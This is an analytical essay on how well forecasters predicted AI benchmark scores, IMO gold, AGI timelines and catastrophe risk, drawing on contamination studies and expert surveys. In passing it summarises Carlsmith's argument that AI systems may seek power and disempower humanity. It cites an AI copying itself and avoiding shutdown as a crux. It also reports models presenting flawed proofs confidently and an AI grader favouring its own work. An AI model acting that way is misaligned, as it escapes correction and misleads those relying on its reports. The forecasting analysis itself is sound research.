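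Metaculus users had less left to predict when they made their later forecasts, which look very accurate. Barnett's question closed with a median of 95%, almost exactly the 94.8% result, but it stayed open until 1 January 2025, more than three months after o1's score was public.

In July 2022, Metaculus users forecast MMLU scores of 88% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 93% especially interesting because it implied that a single model would match specialists on written exams in many subjects. Metaculus users later forecast 94.6% for 2025, so the 2022 forecast was probably close, though only the actual result could confirm that.

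Errors measured in points also become less informative as scores approach 100%. The Metaculus crowd's forecast of 88% on MATH for June 2025 could be at most 12 points too low. It implied that the best system would fail 12 of every 100 problems, but by the end of 2024 the best system failed about five.

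## Whether the misses reflect real capability or flawed benchmarks

A forecaster who had expected much lower scores could argue that the tests were at fault, because scores can rise faster than ability. The test questions may have been in a system's training data. The answer key may contain mistakes. Developers may prepare a system for one kind of question, so that it does much worse on others. A system may also take the test with tools, such as the ability to run code, that earlier systems and human contestants did not have.

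Researchers have found evidence of each of these problems. How much they matter for the forecasts depends on whether they affected the record-setting systems and whether they raised or lowered scores.

### Leaked test questions

MATH's problems and solutions are on public websites, so a developer who trains a model on internet text may include them by accident. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs of this in Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, by giving a model the first part of a MATH problem and letting it continue. A model that has never seen the problem is unlikely to guess its exact ending.

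One of these openings was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it with the exact words of the original problem, which asks for how many such n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question and answered it wrongly.

The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60% of the text. MATH-500 is a set of 500 MATH problems, and LiveMathBench is a newer test from May 2025.

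| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math also answered 53.6% of the MATH problems correctly when given only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

Leaked questions can also make a training method look better than it is. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5's MATH scores rose even when training rewarded its answers at random, which should teach a model nothing. Wu and colleagues got the same result on MATH, then repeated the test on newly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen before. On these, only rewards for correct answers gave a reliable improvement. The random rewards had probably made the model better at recalling MATH answers it had already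 memorized.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar test. After seeing 80% of each problem, two Qwen models answered 58% and 60% of the MATH problems correctly, but only 0% and 3% of the AIME 2025 problems. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of leakage, because AIME problems are harder than most MATH problems. A model can also sometimes guess the rest of a problem from 80% of its text. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama exactly completed 18% of the MATH problems from the same share of the text.

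None of these models held the MATH record, and a result for Qwen doesn't show how much GPT-4 or o1 had memorised. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading commercial models as well. It compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results implied, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a student contest run by Harvard and MIT, perhaps because fewer people copy its problems to other sites.

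AIME is one of the sources of MATH's problems, so MATH scores may be too high by a similar amount. Taking 10 to 20 points off the record of 94.8% would leave about 75% to 85%, close to the AI experts' median forecast of 80% for 2024, so inflation that large would account for much of their miss.

### Scores on new problems

One way to measure the inflation is to write a new test as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a 2021 set of school word problems. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. One of the new problems asks at what price Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make a $24 profit.

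Annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from AI. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped every problem where the two answers differed. After a quality check, the team dropped more problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

The team then checked whether the two tests were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Annotators who had to pick out the one new problem in a group of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-2, whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

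Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems in GSM1k, and the drop appeared at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral model families. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, did 6% worse on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the leading models' good results. The models' developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The team prefers the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

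GSM1k is a careful experiment, but it provides only limited evidence about MATH, because the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, where memorising answers can add only a few points. Zhang and colleagues also mention a study by Saurabh Srivastava and others, who changed the numbers in existing problems and found signs of substantial leakage from MATH even in leading models.

A rough calculation suggests that leakage made the MATH miss look larger than it was, but probably didn't cause it. If a system has memorised a share *c* of the problems and solves a share *a* of the others, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. If the record system had memorised 54.6% of MATH, the share that Qwen2.5-Math could complete, its score of 94.8% would mean that it solved 88.5% of the other problems. For that figure to be 80%, the AI experts' median forecast, it would need to have memorised 74% of the test.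 The calculation assumes that the memorised problems are about as hard as the others.

Results on new contest problems support this. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 solved less than 10% of the problems in HMMT 2025, held in February 2025. Scores rose sharply with o1, the model that set the MATH record, and kept rising with later models. Models released before the contest could not have trained on its problems. By late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT 2025, while the top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4% and 66.8%.

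GPT-5 came out after both contests, so its training data may have included the problems. The team also found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem online, though these were mostly easy. The earlier rise that began with o1 is therefore better evidence of real ability than GPT-5's score.

### MMLU's answer key

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They published these 5,700 questions as MMLU-Redux and estimate from them that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some have the wrong answer in the key, some have more than one correct option, and others leave out necessary information, such as an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without giving it. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, including one whose marked answer for preventing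 Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

A wrong answer key usually lowers a strong system's score, because the system loses points for correct answers. If a system answers 92% of the sound questions correctly and gets credit on a third of the 6.5% of questions that are flawed, its MMLU score would be 0.935 × 92% + 0.065 × 33%, or about 88%. That is almost four points below its accuracy on the sound questions.

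Gema and colleagues compared published scores for whole subjects with scores on the error-free questions in their sample. In virology, GPT-4o scored 60% on the whole subject and 91% on the error-free questions, and nine other leading models also scored more than 25 points higher on the error-free questions. In professional law, where the errors have more to do with unstated assumptions about which country's law applies, some models scored slightly lower on the error-free questions.

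The changes in single subjects are less reliable than the overall pattern. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% on the error-free questions, and one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94%. Removing flawed questions could reduce a score from 91% to 43% only if more than four-fifths of the questions were flawed. The two sets of scores must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the evaluators ran the models.

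Errors in MMLU's answer key would have made scores too high only if models had memorised the wrong answers. Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Memorisation could have partly offset the errors' effect in a few subjects, but across the whole test the errors probably made the record score lower than it should have been. The forecasters therefore probably underestimated progress on MMLU by more than the published scores suggest.

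### Should GPT-4 with a code interpreter have counted?

In August 2023, a few weeks after the second deadline in Steinhardt's contest, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs while it works on a problem. The record without tools was 69.6%. A commenter on Steinhardt's article argued that the score should count on Metaculus because the question's text did not rule out tools.

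Someone who had helped collect the human results for MATH disagreed. The rule against tools came from a comment on an earlier Metaculus question in 2022, though the commenter accepted that the newer question might not have repeated it. The people who tested human performance on MATH did not allow calculators, and the AMC and AIME contests do not allow them either.

The main argument was that, with a code interpreter, MATH partly measures whether a system can turn a problem into a short program. Every AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can often try all 1,000 possibilities. Another example is finding the last three digits of 7²⁰²⁵. Someone working by hand has to notice that the last three digits of powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, so the answer is the last three digits of 7⁵ = 16,807, or 807. A one-line program finds the answer without that insight. The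 same commenter thought calculators were fine on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Solving problems by programming is a real and useful ability, so 84.3% was a real result. But the forecasters had started from scores without tools, so adding a tool changed the test partway through the trend. The difference of almost 15 points was larger than the error in either Steinhardt's or the Metaculus crowd's July 2022 forecast for MATH.

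The dispute hardly matters for the XPT's forecast for 2024, because OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024 without running any code, well above the disputed score.

### Final answers and proofs in early 2025

MATH and AIME don't test whether a system can prove that its answer is right. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested this with the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems require full proofs. They gave the problems to several models within hours of release, so the problems could not have been in the training data. Each model tried every problem four times.

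Each of the four graders had been on a national Olympiad team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently graded the proofs for each problem out of seven points, with partial credit. They didn't know which model had written the proofs in the first batch, but the team later graded some newer models without full anonymity.

| Model | Points out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
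| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 5% |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2% |

Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The most common errors were logical gaps, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

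Some of the errors seem to come from training that rewards final answers. Developers often tell a model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can check it, and many models put boxed answers in proofs that didn't need them. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the conditions. Its reasoning then became confused about whether the answer had to be a single whole number, and it boxed only 2.

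In early 2025, scores on final-answer tests overstated models' broader mathematical ability. The kinds of model that matched top contestants on AIME could barely write a proof. But the XPT's question about MATH concerned final answers, and the models also did well on new problems of that type.

### The July 2025 Olympiad and its graders

Just before the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score, but described the starting point as high because of Google's AlphaProof. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had reached silver level, although people had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days. The step to gold was therefore smaller than the USA Olympiad scores suggest.

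Within days of the contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points out of 42, exactly the minimum for gold. Both had solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. The companies differed in who checked the work:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Three former Olympiad medallists, chosen by the company | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
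| Basis for the score | Agreement among the three graders | The marking criteria used for students |

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites DeepMind's announcement that its system "officially achieves gold-medal standard". That result is better evidence because DeepMind did not pick the graders.

Scores for proofs depend heavily on who grades them. Petrov and colleagues tried replacing their human graders with AI models, which were given the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9. o4-mini was much closer to the human graders overall, but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models, including its own. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's human graders were biased in this way, but nobody independent of the company chose them.

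Public models did much worse on the same six problems. Balunovic and colleagues had human experts grade the models' proofs, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. Each model had written 32 proofs per problem and picked the best one itself. A grader who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that without this selection the scores would have been below 10%.

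Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points under the same procedure. Yet the title of another 2025 paper calls the model "capable of winning gold at IMO 2025". A model's Olympiad score depends heavily on the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them. The public could not use the OpenAI and DeepMind systems in July, so outsiders could check the systems' proofs but not repeat the test.

The sensible interpretation of the XPT's question is that it requires a gold-level score, which DeepMind's system achieved even if OpenAI's result doesn't count. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the forecasts as being about the year in which AI "will win a gold medal" at the Olympiad, and it treats the July results as having achieved this. Neither system literally won a medal, because the Olympiad gives medals only to students, but if the question required an actual medal, no AI could ever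 meet the condition.

Different wording could have changed the outcome. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source system, and neither company's system was open source. Both scores were exactly at the gold threshold, so if each system had lost one more point, both would have earned silver and the XPT's question would have stayed open for at least another year.

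### Test scores and practical usefulness

A benchmark can measure an ability correctly without showing how useful that ability is in practice. MATH and MMLU consist of separate short questions that each contain all the information a system needs, unlike the work in most jobs. An article in Vox quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, on how human workers improve by "picking up small improvements and efficiencies as they work". He sees no easy way to give current models this ability. A benchmark of separate questions can't measure it, so scores could approach 100% even if models made no progress on it.

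The proof studies show a second difficulty. Anyone who uses a model's proof has to check whether it is correct, and the models in early 2025 almost never indicated when it wasn't. If three proofs in ten are right and all ten are presented confidently, an expert has to read all ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro made checking harder by citing theorems that do not exist. Generating the answers can also be expensive. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $200 to get 24 Olympiad answers from GPT-5, and most of them did not earn full marks.

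The forecasting record contains limited evidence on economic effects, but it supports the same conclusion. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but not economic measures. The large rise in AI spending after 2022 isn't good evidence of practical benefit, because companies base spending on what they expect to earn rather than on what the systems already do for their customers.

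These points limit what a high score shows, but they don't make the forecasts of scores more accurate. The XPT's participants weren't asked to forecast how useful a system would be when it reached 90% on MMLU. Someone could be right that AI would have little economic effect by 2025 and still have badly underestimated scores on MATH.

### Which misses remain

The table applies each objection to the four XPT questions.

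| Question | Leaked questions | Wrong answer key | Training for the test | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Miss probably smaller, but remains | Would make the miss larger | Remains for final answers, not for proofs | Remains |
| MMLU | Uncertain | Miss larger | Remains | Remains |
| QuALITY | Untested | Would make the miss larger | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| IMO gold level | Remains, since the problems were new | Does not apply | Remains | Remains |

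Leaked questions could affect the MMLU miss more than the miss on the other large benchmark. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was about 90%, so a few points of inflation could decide whether a result fell inside their range. MMLU's questions came from public websites, and nobody has written a matching set of new questions, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K. Errors in the answer key lower scores, perhaps by a similar amount, though no one has measured the two effects together. Training for the test is a weaker objection, because OpenAI set the 2023 record without training GPT-4 for MMLU.

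The doubts are hardest to settle for QuALITY. The audits of leaked questions described here concern mathematics, and L-Eval's results suggest that a high QuALITY score may reflect good searching more than good reading. The forecasters also did best on this benchmark, with superforecasters giving the actual result a 20% chance.

### Does a flawed test excuse the forecaster?

The XPT asked participants to predict the best score that developers would report. Forecasters who knew that questions leak, that developers train for popular tests and that companies publish their best results should have raised their forecasts to allow for all three. All three were known in 2022, and there were public records of how quickly earlier benchmarks had become too easy.

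Unclear rules are a better excuse for the low forecasts, but they don't justify them. Before the dispute over the code interpreter, a forecaster couldn't be sure whether a score with tools would count. Because allowing tools can only raise the best score, that uncertainty was a reason to widen the forecast range by raising its top end.

Benchmark flaws matter more when someone uses the misses to judge how well a group understands AI. Suppose one forecaster expects real ability of 75% on MATH plus 10 points from leaked questions, while a second expects real ability of 85% and no leakage. Both predict 85%, so we can't tell from the score which of them understood the technology better. A forecaster who predicted 60% could have been wrong about the systems, the test or both.

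The Olympiad result is the hardest of the four to attribute to a flawed test, because the problems were new and human experts graded full proofs. For DeepMind's system, the graders were the Olympiad's own. The superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance, the lowest of the four.

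## 2023 to 2026: how experts and superforecasters revised their dates and risk estimates

Most of the XPT's questions about 2024 test scores and the Olympiad came due in 2024 and 2025. By then many forecasters had given new opinions about AI in response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Someone can expect general AI ten years sooner without thinking it more dangerous, so dates and risk estimates should be considered separately. Some apparent changes of mind also arose because the surveys worded their questions differently and asked different people.

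### AI researchers' dates moved, but their risk estimates did not

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to asking a large group the same questions before and after ChatGPT. Between June and August 2022, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) questioned people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked nearly identical questions in October 2023, and 2,778 researchers answered.

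Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), assuming that science continued without disruption. The combined forecast in 2022 gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

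The median date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included the release of GPT-3. One XPT team, quoted by Hadshar, noted that it went from 2061 to 2059 (AI Impacts' later comparison implies 2060 for the 2022 survey). The median then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an *Asterisk* article on the surveys, admires the foresight of the 352 experts in the 2016 round but finds the 2022 round much less impressive.

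The wording of the question affected researchers' estimates even more than the year they were asked. Their 50% date for when all occupations would become fully automatable was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. This date shouldn't be much later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Yet in 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart. Both moved earlier between the surveys, which is good evidence that researchers as a group came to expect faster progress, but neither date reliably measures what they believe.

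The 2022 and 2023 survey rounds used nearly the same questions, but each had a new sample of a different size, so the results can't show whether any particular researcher changed their mind, or why.

Estimates of risk stayed about the same. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (AlexChalk, 2025) gives the 2023 median probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, as about 5%, and lists the 2022 survey among those with a similar result. The 5% can't be compared directly with the XPT experts' 3% for extinction by 2100, because it covers more than extinction. Even so, 68% of researchers in 2023 thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

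### Good Judgment's superforecasters and Carlsmith's argument

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, collected superforecasters' views on AI before and after ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review a report by Joseph Carlsmith, one of its research analysts. The report argues that AI systems might seek power in ways their developers did not intend and permanently disempower humanity.

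Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises. He estimated the probability of each assuming that the previous ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six hold by 2070. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, can plan, and have "strategic awareness", a working understanding of the world and of their own place in it.

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report individually in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made a last round of forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts.

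| Premise | Carlsmith | Working alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
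| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The overall probability more than tripled, but the product of the medians fell by three-quarters. The two can differ because multiplying the premises' medians isn't the same as taking the median of the forecasters' individual products. A forecaster who gives five premises high probabilities and the sixth nearly zero gets a tiny overall probability, even if nobody else doubts the sixth.

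On the separate premises, the superforecasters became more confident that these systems would arrive by 2070 and would be hard to make safe. The chance of reaching a trillion dollars of damage, calculated by multiplying the first four medians, rose slightly from 8.6% to 10.4%. But they became much less confident that such failures would end in humanity losing control. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the last premise is partly a matter of ethics. Without that premise, the chance of disempowerment fell from about 1.2% to 0.5%.

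We can't attribute these changes to GPT-4 alone. The questions were the same, but the group was larger in May 2023 and its members had argued with one another in the meantime.

In May 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave median probabilities that AGI would exist of 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or have its future drastically curtailed by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives about 2.4%, but this covers a much longer period than the XPT's 0.38% and includes outcomes other than extinction.

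There is no clear sign that superforecasters as a group had brought their AGI dates forward by May 2023. Good Judgment's 40% for AGI by 2070 is much higher than the superforecasters' median of 13% in the survey that followed the XPT, but that survey used a demanding definition of AGI. The XPT itself asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and a straight line between the superforecasters' probabilities for 2050 and 2100 on that question gives about 42% for 2070. Their 74.8% for 2100 is higher than Good Judgment's 60%.

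Carlsmith said the superforecasters' answers had moved him only somewhat towards their lower estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-term questions.

### The XPT's sceptics in April and May 2023

In a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks, just after GPT-4 came out. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the team expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

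The study partly responded to complaints that the XPT's participants had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held moderated one-to-one calls in which each person summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

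| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. This is the best comparison of risk estimates from the months after GPT-4, because the same people answered the same question twice. But it covers only eight weeks and 22 people, whom the team chose because they disagreed. It also started after GPT-4's release, so the starting figures already include any immediate reaction to the model.

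Risk estimates also depend heavily on which outcome forecasters are asked about. When the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their median for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%.

### What the participants gave as their reasons

Rosenberg and colleagues published each participant's reason for changing their estimate. None of the 22 mentioned a forecast that had turned out wrong.

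Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had taken AI more seriously than they expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. A fourth participant gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. A fifth had compared AI with the arrival of modern humans, and learned that other human species had fared less badly than they had thought. The sixth gave no reason. GPT-4 therefore contributed to lower risk estimates in this group by prompting politicians and the public to take AI more seriously.

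The sceptics who raised their estimates had more varied reasons. One worried that conflict might break out while AI systems were gaining control over people but weren't yet clearly superior. Another had learned how much risk some AI developers saw in the technology, and had realised that a collapse followed by extinction after 2100 would count. Two came close to citing the pace of progress. One wrote that rapid advances were outrunning efforts to act responsibly, and the other was very uncertain how quickly new developments might come. But both were describing uncertainty about the future, and neither said that their past forecasts had been too low.

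One sceptic, who had started at 0.000001%, raised their estimate purely by reasoning about probabilities. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their mind, almost certainly upwards. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. For example, if an estimate has a 50% chance of rising tenfold and a 50% chance of staying the same, its expected later value is 5.5 times the present one. The sceptic raised the estimate tenfold, and later tenfold again to 0.0001%.

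The sceptics who lowered their estimates also had varied reasons. One expected AI to stagnate because regulation would restrict open-source work. Another had been "hedging up" because the question was so far in the future, but stopped after working through Carlsmith's premises.

These people did not necessarily ignore their mistakes, because the XPT's questions for 2024 were still open in the spring of 2023. The superforecasters' median year for an AI winning Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, and nobody could know yet that both were too late. Lifland cited his misses in Steinhardt's contest when he brought his Olympiad date forward in 2022, but he was revising a date, not a risk estimate.

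The study suggests that later misses might not have changed estimates of catastrophe much either. The team and the participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding being shut down.

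The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. They defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and their median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists the long gap the sceptics expected between powerful AI and AI dominance as a question for further research. A forecaster who expects humans to stay in control for centuries after powerful AI arrives could move its arrival date earlier without much changing a low estimate of extinction risk by 2100.

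### The LEAP panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts include 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, as well as scientists and people from the AI industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the institute weights the public's answers to represent the US population.

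In those first results, the experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts, and where the two groups differed, the superforecasters often expected slower progress. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

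The first wave, in the summer of 2025, included a question about AI's overall impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers given in the two waves by the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both, and by the public.

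| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed about half of the gap. Their most common choice for the likeliest level was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. Because the same people answered the same question both times, this is strong evidence that the superforecasters revised their views of AI upwards. Individual participants moved in both directions, though. About 15% raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

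The institute's summary gives no reasons for the change, which came in the months after AI systems reached gold-level scores at the 2025 Olympiad. The XPT's superforecasters had thought that result very unlikely. Some panellists may have reacted to that forecasting error, but many other things happened in AI during those nine months.

### Comparing the dates of 2022 and 2026

The eighth wave also included the panel's AGI question, in which forecasters gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened.

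| | XPT, October 2022 | LEAP, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | One AI system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meets three other criteria | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost |
| Condition | None | Assumes that it happens before 2100, which both groups consider 80% likely |
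| Experts' median | 2046 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2060 | 2047 |

On these figures the superforecasters' date moved 13 years earlier and the experts' date four years later, but the two surveys are not directly comparable. LEAP's definition is probably harder to meet, because it covers almost all office work and limits the cost. The institute also describes the definition inconsistently, as outperforming "the top human performance" in a footnote but only the 90th percentile in the main text. The XPT's expert group was also much smaller, and LEAP's includes many economists and policy researchers.

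LEAP's dates are earlier than unconditional dates would be, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 given that assumption, sees only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 overall. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so with the same 80% their unconditional forecast reaches 60% that year and passes 50% in about 2058. These figures are rough because the two medians multiplied to get them may come from different people.

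The XPT's question about Bostrom is a closer match, because it also depends on what people say about AGI and had no such condition. In 2022, experts gave a 45.5% chance that he would say by 2050 that AGI exists. On LEAP's question, experts now give about 40% for the same year. Superforecasters gave 20.5% for 2050 in the XPT and now give about 40% by 2047 in LEAP. The definitions still differ, but both comparisons suggest that superforecasters moved their dates substantially earlier and that experts did not.

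The gap between the groups is easier to interpret than the dates, because both groups in each survey used the same definition. The superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts' in the XPT, but in LEAP the superforecasters' date for AGI is three years earlier. Three years is small compared with the spread of the experts' forecast, whose middle half runs from 2039 to 2065, so the two groups now roughly agree. The superforecasters also expect an AI model to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability, sooner than the experts do, with a median of 2028 compared with 2030.

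*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another LEAP question for measuring forecasters' predictions of other panellists' answers instead of their own beliefs. The AGI question has the same problem because it asks what a panel will agree on. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks a majority of the panel wouldn't admit it until 2050 would answer 2050. A commenter on the criticism points out that researchers often ask people what others think because it encourages honest answers. That may be a good reason to use such questions, but the dates are still partly forecasts of the panel's opinion.

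### Risk estimates after 2023

The LEAP results on dates don't show that superforecasters now consider AI more dangerous. Superforecasters had moved furthest towards expecting a large impact, but they were also the most optimistic about it. In the eighth wave, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. These answers are only weak evidence about extinction estimates, because someone who expects a positive effect overall may still see a small chance of disaster.

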